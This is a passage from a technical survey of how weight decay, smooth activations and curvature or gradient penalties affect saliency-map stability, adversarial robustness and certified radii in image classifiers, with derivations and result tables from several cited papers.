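H = δ(w₁ᵀx) w₁w₁ᵀ + δ(w₂ᵀx) w₂w₂ᵀ,

where δ(·) is the delta function, not a perturbation. Crossing the first crease adds w₁ to the gradient and crossing the second subtracts w₂, which gives the correct total of w₁ − w₂. Each contribution is the same however short the path is, which is why the earlier bound for ReLU counts creases and not distance.

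Softplus rounds each corner of the contour into a bend. For an output of 1 and a β of 10 or more, the curvature of the bend is at most about 0.19β, or 1.9 at β = 10. The gradient still turns through nearly a right angle over the full path, but it turns only a little over any short step.

### Weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty on CIFAR-10

To test these ideas, Dombrowski and colleagues trained 145 versions of their six-layer CIFAR-10 network for the 2020 paper. They combined five strengths of weight decay with ReLU or with softplus at four values of β. For the softplus networks, they also tried a third measure, adding ζ‖H‖_F² to the training loss for each image, with six values of ζ. They estimated this norm from one random vector per image, with a relative error of about 6%.

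They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and compared the gradient maps before and after. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.5%, 1% or 2.5% of the range of pixel values, which reduced accuracy only slightly. At 2.5%, the noise has a typical ℓ2 norm of 1.39 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They made each map by summing the gradient's absolute values over the three colour channels and rescaling the map to a total of 1. They measured similarity mainly by the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for identical maps and does not change when one map is multiplied by a positive constant.

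The table gives the average correlation at the 2.5% noise level without the Hessian penalty, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| λ | ReLU | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 1 | Softplus, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 (85.8%) | 0.34 (85.6%) | 0.61 (85.6%) | 0.67 (84.5%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 (88.6%) | 0.49 (88.8%) | 0.63 (86.8%) | 0.67 (85.4%) |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.62 (86.1%) | 0.64 (86.1%) | 0.71 (83.4%) | 0.85 (77.6%) |
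| 10⁻² | 0.64 (81.4%) | 0.66 (80.4%) | 0.86 (71.7%) | 0.89 (72.0%) |

Weight decay alone nearly doubled the correlation for ReLU, from 0.32 to 0.62, without reducing accuracy. Doubling λ to 10⁻² added only 0.02 and lowered accuracy by almost five points. Softplus with β = 1 and no weight decay did about as well as the stronger decay, but the most stable networks in the table are also the least accurate.

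Softplus with β = 10 barely improved on ReLU at this noise level, but at the 0.5% level it raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.81 without weight decay. This fits the earlier point that a narrow bend softens the effect of only small shifts in a unit's pre-activation.

The Hessian penalty had the largest effect. The next table shows the same correlation for softplus with β = 10.

| ζ | λ = 0 | λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | λ = 5 × 10⁻³ |
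|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 (85.6%) | 0.49 (88.8%) | 0.64 (86.1%) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.73 (85.7%) | 0.73 (88.2%) | 0.66 (85.9%) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 (84.1%) | 0.88 (86.5%) | 0.79 (84.5%) |
| 10⁻² | 0.94 (80.1%) | 0.90 (82.7%) | 0.88 (80.2%) |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that combining all three measures works best. The network they highlight (λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, β = 10, ζ = 10⁻⁶) reaches 0.73, compared with 0.32 for ReLU without weight decay, but the network with the same β and ζ and no weight decay also reaches 0.73. In this combination, weight decay raises accuracy by 2.5 points but does not improve stability.

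Stronger decay even made the maps less stable once the penalty was in use. At ζ = 10⁻⁵, the networks with λ = 0 and λ = 5 × 10⁻³ both had an accuracy of 85.6%, but the correlation was 0.84 for the first and 0.72 for the second. A plausible reason is that decay shrinks both the outputs and the raw Hessian, so a fixed ζ constrains the relative curvature less.

The paper lists one network per setting, and a few results look like chance variation in training. One network with λ = 10⁻² reached only 64.4% accuracy, while networks with slightly more and slightly less Hessian penalty reached about 80%. Differences of one or two hundredths in these tables therefore mean little.

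Other explanation methods also became more stable with the combination. At the same noise level, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. LRP was more stable on the unprotected network than the plain gradient was on the protected one. LRP's stability is not necessarily a merit, since a method can also be stable because it responds little to the network it is supposed to explain.

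### Random noise is a weak test

The 2020 paper describes its noisy images as adversarially perturbed, although the noise was not optimised. The difference this can make depends on the Hessian H. Small Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation s changes the gradient by about Hδ, and the mean squared length of this change is s²‖H‖_F², by the same calculation that underlies the Frobenius norm estimate. An attacker limited to the same typical length, s√d, can align the perturbation with the direction of greatest curvature and change the gradient by about s√d‖H‖₂.

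The attacker's advantage is therefore √d‖H‖₂/‖H‖_F. It equals 1 if the function bends equally in all directions and √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, if it bends in only one. Two networks with equal correlations under noise could differ under attack by any factor in that range. The experiments show that weight decay makes gradients more stable on average, but the argument that it also protects against a targeted attack relies on the bounds.

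### Scale and relative change

The raw Hessian norm is also a poor guide to stability across training settings, as three of the softplus networks show.

| λ | β | ζ | Hessian norm | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 59.2 | 0.61 |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 | 0.84 |

The first two networks have nearly the same correlation, although their Hessian norms differ by a factor of six. The last two have similar Hessian norms but quite different correlations. How much the map changes depends on the size of the change Hδ relative to the gradient. Weight decay shrinks both, so part of the fall in the Hessian norm is just rescaling. Rescaling cannot explain the whole fall, because it would not affect the correlation, which still rose.

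Srinivas and colleagues give a bound on the relative change, which uses the normalised curvature. Let C be its largest value within a distance r of x, leaving out the small constant in the denominator. The derivation has three steps:

1. The logarithm of the gradient norm changes by at most ‖H‖₂/‖∇f‖₂ ≤ C per unit of distance. At distance s from x, the gradient norm is therefore at most exp(Cs)‖∇f(x)‖₂.
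2. The Hessian norm at any point is at most C times the gradient norm there, so within distance r it never exceeds C exp(Cr)‖∇f(x)‖₂.
3. By the path-length bound, the gradient changes by at most r times this amount.

Dividing by the original gradient norm gives

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖₂ / ‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ rC exp(rC).

When rC is small, the right-hand side is close to rC. The average normalised curvature of the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was 271, so a perturbation of length 0.001 could change its gradient by roughly 27%. When Srinivas and colleagues combined their low-curvature design with a penalty on the gradient norm, the average curvature fell to 25, which reduces that change to about 2.5%. Accuracy fell only from 77.4% to 77.3%. These percentages are rough because they use curvature averaged over images, while the bound uses the largest curvature in the neighbourhood.

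The experimental results matched the prediction. Srinivas and colleagues added random noise of lengths between 0.001 and 0.1 to images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the relative change in the gradient was about ten times smaller for the low-curvature networks than for the standard ones. A worst-case perturbation could change the gradient considerably more than random noise does. Weight decay was the same throughout, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of decay on its own.

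### Smoothing only the explanation

Explanations can be smoothed without retraining the network. In the 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions but computed explanation maps from a copy with softplus activations, with β around 1. As they lowered β, the maps of manipulated images moved away from the attacker's target and back towards the original maps. When they attacked the smoothed method directly, the resulting maps were further from their targets, even though the perturbations were at least as large. SmoothGrad, which is equivalent to softplus smoothing for a single unit, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

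The drawback is that the map then describes the softplus copy rather than the ReLU network that made the prediction. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack at β = 30, because at lower values the copy's gradient map no longer resembled the ReLU network's.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) swapped a smooth activation into a trained ResNet-50. The altered network's accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Its maps were almost perfectly stable, but they explained a classifier that no longer worked.

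### Worst-case tests and the role of the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues also provide the worst-case test that the CIFAR-10 experiments lacked. For each image, they search for the bounded perturbation that rotates the gradient map the most, with a penalty for changing the output. They rescale both maps to length 1, so the distance they report depends only on direction and equals 2 sin(α/2) for an angle α between the maps. They take the gradient of the log-probability instead of the logit, and the softmax gives the log-probability a useful second derivative even in ReLU networks.

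| Training of ResNet-50 | Sensitivity of the map | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 0.61 | 77% |
| Smooth activation from the start | 0.10 | 75% |
| Smooth activation after training | 0.00 | 10% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 | 84% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% |
| Larger learning rate | 0.10 | 83% |

A sensitivity of 0.61 means the gradient turns by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means it turns by about 6 degrees. Training with a smooth activation also protected the gradient against an optimised attack, but lowered accuracy by two points. The results varied widely between images or runs, with a spread of 0.5 around the sensitivity for ordinary training.

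The last row is evidence against the idea that smooth activations are needed. A ReLU network was trained with a larger learning rate, close to the point at which training becomes unstable. Its gradients were just as stable, and it was considerably more accurate. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that large steps steer training towards solutions with low weight-space sharpness, and that under certain assumptions this also lowers the curvature with respect to the input. One assumption is that a ratio involving the layers' activations, weights and input derivatives does not fall as the learning rate rises.

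This finding may also be relevant to weight decay. In networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50, weight decay raises the effective learning rate, which could stabilise gradients. The comparison did not test weight decay separately, so this is a conjecture.

Transformers are often explained with a different kind of map, which estimates importance from the attention weights. Input curvature does not govern the stability of these maps, and measures that stabilised gradients often failed to stabilise them. According to Mehrpanah and colleagues, their stability is limited by how sharply attention can concentrate on a few positions. Larger query and key weights allow sharper concentration, and a higher learning rate made those weights larger. Weight decay might therefore help by keeping those weights small, an effect unrelated to the Hessian.

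### What to hold fixed when measuring stability

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps more stable under input noise but less stable relative to changes in the output. On CIFAR-10, the second measure, for which lower is better, rose from 2.33 to 2.55. The two results need not conflict, because the second measure divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes the logits move less, which raises the ratio even if the map has not become more volatile.

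Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that most tests of explanation methods largely ignore differences in the network's output. If the network responds differently to two inputs, their maps should differ too, and a test that penalises this difference counts a property of the network as a fault of the method. Weight decay and smooth activations change the network, so a more stable map may simply describe a smoother function accurately.

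Other researchers change the attribution method rather than the network. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide each step's change in output among the pixels with weights proportional to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel i. They split the change in the map into a part from the change in the output along the path and a part from the change in the pixel weights. Their bound on the part from the pixel weights is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the gradient divided by τ, so a larger τ can compensate for high curvature. Across eleven networks, the method was on average about 47 times as stable as the next best. But as τ grows, the pixel weights approach equality and the map stops distinguishing between pixels, so here too stability has to be weighed against usefulness. At τ = 3, the method did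 about as well as the best existing methods on tests of whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the prediction.

Certified guarantees are still hard to obtain for gradient-based maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) measures the share of pixels whose importance label is guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within a given radius. At the input layer, this share was close to zero for most backpropagation-based methods. LRP was the exception, which is consistent with its high correlations on CIFAR-10.

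### Stable gradients that mislead

Even a perfectly stable gradient can be misleading. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the score reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 · income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient becomes (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender now appears irrelevant.

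The score is linear, so its curvature is zero and no perturbation of the input can change its gradient. But the data determine the gradient only in directions in which real applicants vary, which leaves it free in the others. Anders and colleagues prove that the same is true of classifiers in general when the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The smallest weights that reproduce the bank's original scores are about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so weight decay does favour a gradient that better reflects the bank's real criteria, but a bank that wants to hide those criteria would not use it.

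## From low curvature to resistance against misclassification

Small adversarial changes to an input can still change the prediction of a network with stable gradients. The linear score 3x₁ − 4x₂ in the background section has the same gradient everywhere, yet moving each input by 0.02 changed the predicted class. How much low curvature protects a prediction depends on the slope of the loss and how much the loss must rise before the prediction changes.

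### The smallest misclassifying perturbation

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) derives bounds that combine these three quantities. Let ℓ be the loss as a function of the input, and t the loss above which the prediction is wrong. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss, t is log 2, the loss when both classes have probability ½. The margin c = t − ℓ(x) is how much the loss must rise to cause a misclassification. Let g be the gradient of ℓ at x, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H. The derivation assumes ν ≥ 0 and approximates the loss near x by its second-order Taylor expansion.

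The lower bound takes three steps:

1. The linear term gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
2. The quadratic term ½δᵀHδ is at most ½ν‖δ‖², because no direction bends upwards more strongly than ν.
3. A perturbation of length r therefore raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the shortest length that could be enough.

The result, with all norms ℓ2, is

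‖δ‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

The upper bound follows from moving along u, the unit eigenvector that belongs to ν. A step of length r along u, in whichever direction the loss does not initially fall, raises the loss by exactly |gᵀu|r + ½νr². The loss reaches the threshold at the length given by the same formula with |gᵀu| in place of ‖g‖, so the smallest misclassifying perturbation cannot be longer than this.

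The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the alignment |gᵀu|/‖g‖ averaged 0.43 in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and rose to 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples. Two random directions would give about 0.02. For c = 1, ‖g‖ = 10 and ν = 20, the smallest perturbation is between 0.092 and 0.167 when the alignment is 0.43, and between 0.092 and 0.100 when it is 0.90.

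The form of the cross-entropy loss explains part of this alignment. The two-class Hessian derived earlier contains the term q(1 − q)∇m∇mᵀ, where m is the logit difference and q is the probability of the wrong class. This term adds curvature only along ∇m, which is parallel to the loss gradient. If fine-tuning makes the logits more linear, the rest of the Hessian shrinks, so the alignment should rise.

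### When curvature matters

Writing ρ for the ratio 2νc/‖g‖², the lower bound becomes

(c/‖g‖) · 2/(1 + √(1 + ρ)).

The first factor is the distance at which a linear loss would reach the threshold. The second corrects for curvature and depends only on ρ. When ρ is small, the correction is about 1 − ρ/4 and the slope almost entirely determines the bound. When ρ is large, the bound approaches √(2c/ν), which does not depend on the slope. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes neither ρ nor the bound.

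The table gives the lower bound for c = 1.

| | ν = 0 | ν = 20 | ν = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖g‖ = 10 | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.027 |
| ‖g‖ = 5 | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.029 |

At ‖g‖ = 10 and ν = 20, ρ is 0.4. Removing the curvature would increase the bound by only 9%, while halving the slope would increase it by 67%. But at ν = 2,000 with the same ‖g‖, ρ is 40, and halving the slope increases the bound by less than 10%, while lowering ν to 20 more than triples it.

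Because ρ has the squared slope in its denominator, low curvature helps more in a network that already has small gradients. Reducing ν from 20 to zero increases the bound by 31% at ‖g‖ = 5, compared with 9% at ‖g‖ = 10.

These bounds apply to the quadratic approximation. A network can have a small gradient and Hessian at x and still bend sharply a short distance away, in which case the true smallest perturbation is shorter than the formula gives.

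### Training for low curvature

Adversarial training itself lowers curvature. When the loss surface is nearly linear, an attack with one full-sized gradient step is almost as effective as one with twenty steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their ResNet-18 before and after adversarial fine-tuning, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the single-step attack but only 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, it classified 61.0% and 56.9% correctly.

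To test whether low curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained networks for low curvature without any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), starts from a normally trained network and fine-tunes it for 20 epochs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient ∇ℓ(x).
2. Take the sign of each entry and rescale the result to length 1, which gives a direction z.
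3. Compute the gradient again at x + hz, a short distance h away.
4. Add a multiple of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² to the loss, and update the weights.

The difference between the two gradients is approximately hHz, so the penalty targets curvature in the direction z. Averaging over random directions would penalise the full Frobenius norm, but only a few eigenvalues of H are large, and the gradient points roughly along the eigenvector of the largest. The method also works on ReLU networks because, with a finite step, the difference includes changes in the gradient at creases between the two points.

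The paper gives h = 1.5 for pixels scaled from 0 to 255, which would move each of the 3,072 entries by only 0.03 levels. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the same h would move each entry by about 7 levels, close to the attack budget of 8, so the stated scale may be wrong.

The table compares CURE with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
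|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training, with a similar loss of clean accuracy. Later tests with stronger attacks confirmed the gain, although it was smaller than first reported. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on both CURE networks, and robust accuracy fell to 33.7% for the ResNet-18 and 38.5% for the WideResNet. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell by a similar amount, to 44.0%. Many defences of that period lost 20 percentage points or more in the same evaluation.

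CURE also makes the loss less steep, so these results do not show that curvature alone is responsible. The term q(1 − q)∇m∇mᵀ grows with the square of the logits' slope, so a network can lower the curvature penalty by reducing that slope. When Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, CURE reduced the average gradient norm from 19.7 to 8.9, as did a direct penalty on the gradient norm.

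The local linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues raises the same difficulty. They penalised both the linearity error γ(ε, x) and the change in the loss that the gradient predicts at the worst point. With only the linearity error penalised, their CIFAR-10 network kept 49.4% accuracy under a strong targeted attack, and adding the gradient term raised this only to 51.1%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the gradient term raised robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%. Penalising the linearity error evidently accounts for much of the robustness, but steep logits also increase the linearity error of the cross-entropy, so this penalty too acts partly on the slope.

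### Low curvature without robustness

Srinivas and colleagues separate the effects of curvature and gradient steepness more cleanly, because some of their networks have low curvature and steep gradients. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over two runs. The last column gives accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack of size 0.2.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Clean | Attacked |
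|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (near-ReLU) | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

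Softplus with weight decay reduced the Hessian norm nearly sixfold and normalised curvature nearly fourfold, but robust accuracy hardly changed. The result was similar at smaller budgets. At size 0.05, the standard network had 60.0% robust accuracy and the softplus network 60.9%. All these networks used the same weight decay, so the difference between the first two rows mainly reflects the activation function.

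The gradient norm separates the networks by robust accuracy far better than curvature does. The three networks with an average gradient norm of 18 or more had robust accuracies of 16% to 18%, and the four with a norm below 10 had 38% to 45%. The softplus and adversarially trained networks had nearly equal normalised curvature, yet their robust accuracies differed by almost 29 points.

Low curvature helped a little once the gradients were small. The low-curvature design added 1.6 points to the standard network but 4.6 points to the network with a gradient penalty. The ratio ρ predicts this pattern, although the two designs may also interact in other ways during training.

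A bound from the same paper shows why curvature cannot replace a small slope. If the normalised curvature within distance r of x is at most C, then a perturbation of length r changes the loss by at most

r‖∇f(x)‖ · (1 + ½rC exp(rC)).

The slope multiplies the whole expression, while curvature affects only the second term in the brackets. Even with C = 0, the loss can change by r‖∇f(x)‖. Srinivas and colleagues describe low curvature as necessary for robustness, but this upper bound shows only that low curvature and a small slope together are sufficient. For example, a loss that bends downwards can have high curvature and be harder to raise.

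The bounds still do not explain why softplus helped so little. If we put the table's averages into the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with c = log 2 and the Hessian norm in place of ν, softplus should nearly double the smallest misclassifying perturbation, from 0.012 to 0.023. This estimate is rough because the values vary widely between images, but we would still expect a visible gain.

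One likely reason is that the Hessian at a point overstates the curvature of near-ReLU networks. A lower β spreads out each unit's bend without reducing the total change in its slope. This greatly lowers the Hessian norm at a typical point and stabilises gradients over very short distances, but an attack of size 0.2 can still move the inputs of many units across the entire bend.

Srinivas and colleagues repeated the comparison with the targeted version of PGD from AutoAttack. Under this attack, the standard network kept 22.1% accuracy, the softplus network 23.9%, the network with a gradient penalty 50.3% and the adversarially trained network 55.2%. The paper does not state the budget for this test, so these figures are useful only for comparing the networks. Combining CURE with a gradient penalty gave the highest accuracy under attack, 60.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.7% to 74.2%.

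All these budgets are small. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on the same images allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, almost nine times the largest attack in the table, and the adversarially trained network was trained only on perturbations of size 0.1. The gradient penalty and adversarial training may not perform so similarly at larger budgets.

### Penalising the gradient norm

Early results for gradient penalties were promising. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) reported in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a gradient penalty increased robustness at least as much as adversarial training.

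Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out when small gradients are enough. Let the margin be the correct class's output minus the largest other output, and let ∇ℓ be the gradient of that difference. No perturbation of norm at most ε can change the prediction if

ε‖∇ℓ‖\* + ω(ε) ≤ margin,

where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm and ω(ε) is the largest linearity error over all inputs. A robust network thus needs a large margin, a small gradient and a small linearity error at the same time.

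To avoid differentiating the gradient, Finlay and Oberman estimate its norm from the loss at two points, as (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h, where d points in the direction of steepest increase. The estimate includes some error from the loss not being linear, so penalising it also discourages curvature. On CIFAR-10, their ReLU network with a strong penalty took 5 hours to train, compared with 12 for adversarial training on attacks of size 8/255. The gradient penalty gave higher accuracy than adversarial training on clean images (91.0% versus 83.7%) and under attacks of size 2/255 (81.5% versus 77.1%), but lower accuracy at 8/255 (41.3% versus 54.0%). A penalty at x constrains the loss most strongly near x, which may be why its advantage disappeared at the larger attack size.

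On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came closer to the robustness of adversarial training by penalising the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient in Swin-B, a transformer with smooth activations. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, the network kept 51.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was about the same as with adversarial training, and training took 63% as long per batch. A normally trained Swin-B kept 0% accuracy even at 1/255, so smooth activations alone did not protect it.

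However, smooth activations made it possible to train with the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and made versions that used GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU, along with one that kept ReLU. They briefly fine-tuned each version, then trained it with the gradient penalty.

| Activation | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
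| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |

With adversarial training instead of the penalty, all three activations gave between 31% and 34%. The ReLU network trained with the penalty also lost most of its clean accuracy. The gap in the table therefore reflects a failure to optimise the penalty. In a ReLU network, the gradient at x describes only the linear piece that contains x. Changing the weights can lower the slope of that piece while leaving steep pieces next to it, and the penalty's derivative does not account for the change in slope when a boundary between pieces moves across x.

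Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results show that gradient penalties can still work with ReLU. Their finite step compares the loss at two points, so the penalty is affected by any crease between them, which probably makes it easier to optimise. The two experiments also differ in dataset, architecture and penalty strength.

Training with these penalties is slower than ordinary training because it requires computing second derivatives. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 2.5 times, while Mehrpanah and colleagues report about 4 times for explicit curvature-related penalties. Softplus and weight decay add almost no training time, but in the comparison on CIFAR-100 they did not provide the robustness that the gradient penalty did.

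The size of the gradient may not fully explain robustness either. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained Swin-B to align its logit gradients with the edges in each image, without penalising their norm. This network had 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, well below the network trained with the norm penalty but far above one trained normally.

### Guarantees from curvature bounds

Accuracy under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. A robustness certificate instead gives a radius around x within which no perturbation can change the prediction. The lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues becomes a certificate if we replace ν, the curvature at one point, with a proven limit on curvature everywhere.

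Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, do this for the logits. Let m be the correct logit minus another logit at x, ∇m its gradient, and L a number such that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The certified ℓ2 radius is

(‖∇m‖/L) · (√(1 + 2Lm/‖∇m‖²) − 1),

and the smallest value over all the other classes applies. For m = 1, ‖∇m‖ = 5 and L = 20, the radius is 0.153, as in the earlier table, but it now holds for the network itself.

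A simpler certificate divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant K. If K is 10 in this example, the certified radius is 0.1, because this method assumes the steepest possible slope from the start. The curvature certificate gives a larger radius when L is below 2K(K − ‖∇m‖)/m, which is 100 here. The curvature certificate is therefore most useful where the slope at x is well below the network's maximum.

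ReLU networks have no finite L because their gradients jump at the boundaries between linear regions. This kind of certificate therefore requires smooth activations, although robustness itself does not. The gradient must change at a limited rate, but a second derivative need not exist everywhere, so ELU qualifies.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, had earlier used a curvature limit to search for the nearest point on the decision boundary. For a chosen number η, they minimise

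½‖x′ − x‖² + η · m(x′)

over all points x′. The first term contributes the identity matrix to the Hessian, and the second contributes η times the Hessian of m. If |η| is at most 1/L, the second cannot outweigh the first, so the function is convex and ordinary optimisation finds its true minimum. By duality, that minimum never exceeds half the squared distance to the boundary. Singla and Feizi choose the η that gives the best guarantee. If the minimising point happens to lie on the boundary, it is the nearest misclassified point, and no certificate could be larger.

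Both methods depend on how tight the bound L is. Singla and Feizi bound the Hessian using the weight norms and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation, much like the product bounds in the weight decay section. Their bound loosens quickly with depth. For normally trained sigmoid networks on MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.49 with two layers but 0.005 with four. A certificate that uses only first-order information gave a radius of 0.20 for the four-layer network.

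Adding L to the training loss raised the average radius for four layers to 1.05, while the first-order certificate reached only 0.41, and clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.4%. The penalty depends only on the weights and the choice of activation, so it resembles weight decay, but it acts on the combination of weights that limits curvature. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the search found the exact nearest misclassified point for 44% of test images with two layers and 20% with four, compared with 2% and 0.01% without the penalty.

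Entesari and colleagues compute L by combining layers one at a time. If a network first applies g and then f, with Lipschitz constants K_g and K_f and curvature limits L_g and L_f, then

L ≤ K_f · L_g + K_g² · L_f.

The slope of the earlier part appears squared for the same reason that the early layers' norms appear twice in the Hessian bound. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the layers' curvature limits add up instead of multiplying with depth.

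A six-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with this limit as a penalty had 62.1% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 52.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, and 29.2% at three times that radius. With standard training, the same architecture had 61.9% clean accuracy but no certified accuracy at either radius. On a network whose layers already had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the penalty raised certified accuracy at the larger radius from 26.5% to 31.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

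The curvature limit can also prove that an attack exists. Entesari and colleagues bound how far m can stay above its linear prediction, which gives a radius within which some perturbation must succeed. For another six-layer network, with 56.2% clean accuracy, the certificates proved that at least 47.2% of test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 36/255, and the attack guarantees proved that at most 49.7% were. A PGD attack left 48.5% correctly classified. These networks are far less accurate on clean images than the residual networks above, for which similar curvature limits are much harder to keep small.

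## What weight decay does to adversarial accuracy

Weight decay adds almost no computation, but in standard training it has raised robust accuracy mainly in small models on easy tasks. It has not come close to replacing adversarial training at the usual perturbation budgets. Within adversarial training, however, changing the weight decay coefficient λ can change robust accuracy by several percentage points.

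### Weight decay in place of adversarial training

Galloway and colleagues argued in 2018 that weight decay is sounder than adversarial training. If the perturbation size ε in adversarial training is larger than an example's distance from an ideal boundary, the perturbed example belongs to the other class, and training on it with the original label teaches the classifier to mislabel it. Too much weight decay only makes the classifier underfit.

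They tested this on the linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s described earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues reported 99% error for such a classifier under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. When they trained the classifier with ℓ2 weight decay, starting from the difference between the two class means, the error under this attack fell to 59%, while clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%.

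Adversarial training did better on the same test, with about 29% error under attack and roughly the same clean error as weight decay. An extremely strong ℓ1 penalty lowered the error under attack to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues doubted that this classifier would withstand other attacks. At a training budget of 0.5, adversarial training failed altogether, as their argument predicts.

The evidence for weight decay comes from a different attack, which changes a few pixels by any amount. Setting about 20 of the 784 pixels to white reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance, while the classifier with ℓ2 decay lost accuracy slowly. This fits the earlier discussion of dual norms, since training against ℓ∞ perturbations favours a small ℓ1 norm and so concentrates the weight on few pixels. But the researchers chose which pixels to change by looking at the largest weights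 of the adversarially trained classifier and of one with an ℓ1 penalty, so the attack used on the classifier with ℓ2 decay was apparently designed for other models.

The small network in the CIFAR-10 experiment used both weight decay and adversarial training, so the experiment does not compare the two methods. This network had four layers and 0.4% as many parameters as the wide residual network of Mądry and colleagues. Adding weight decay with λ = 10⁻³ raised its accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 points for most perturbation budgets below 16/255. The larger network was still more accurate up to a budget of about 40/255, five times the usual one.

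The small network withstood random damage better, keeping 63.1% accuracy when 26% of the pixel values were randomly swapped, compared with 31.7% for the larger network. An attack that could change 1% of the pixels and searched for the most damaging ones succeeded almost as often against the small network (26.9%) as against the large one (28.4%). The networks differ in size, depth and training, so even the result for random damage is only weak evidence about the effect of weight decay.

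### Smaller gradients and harder evasion

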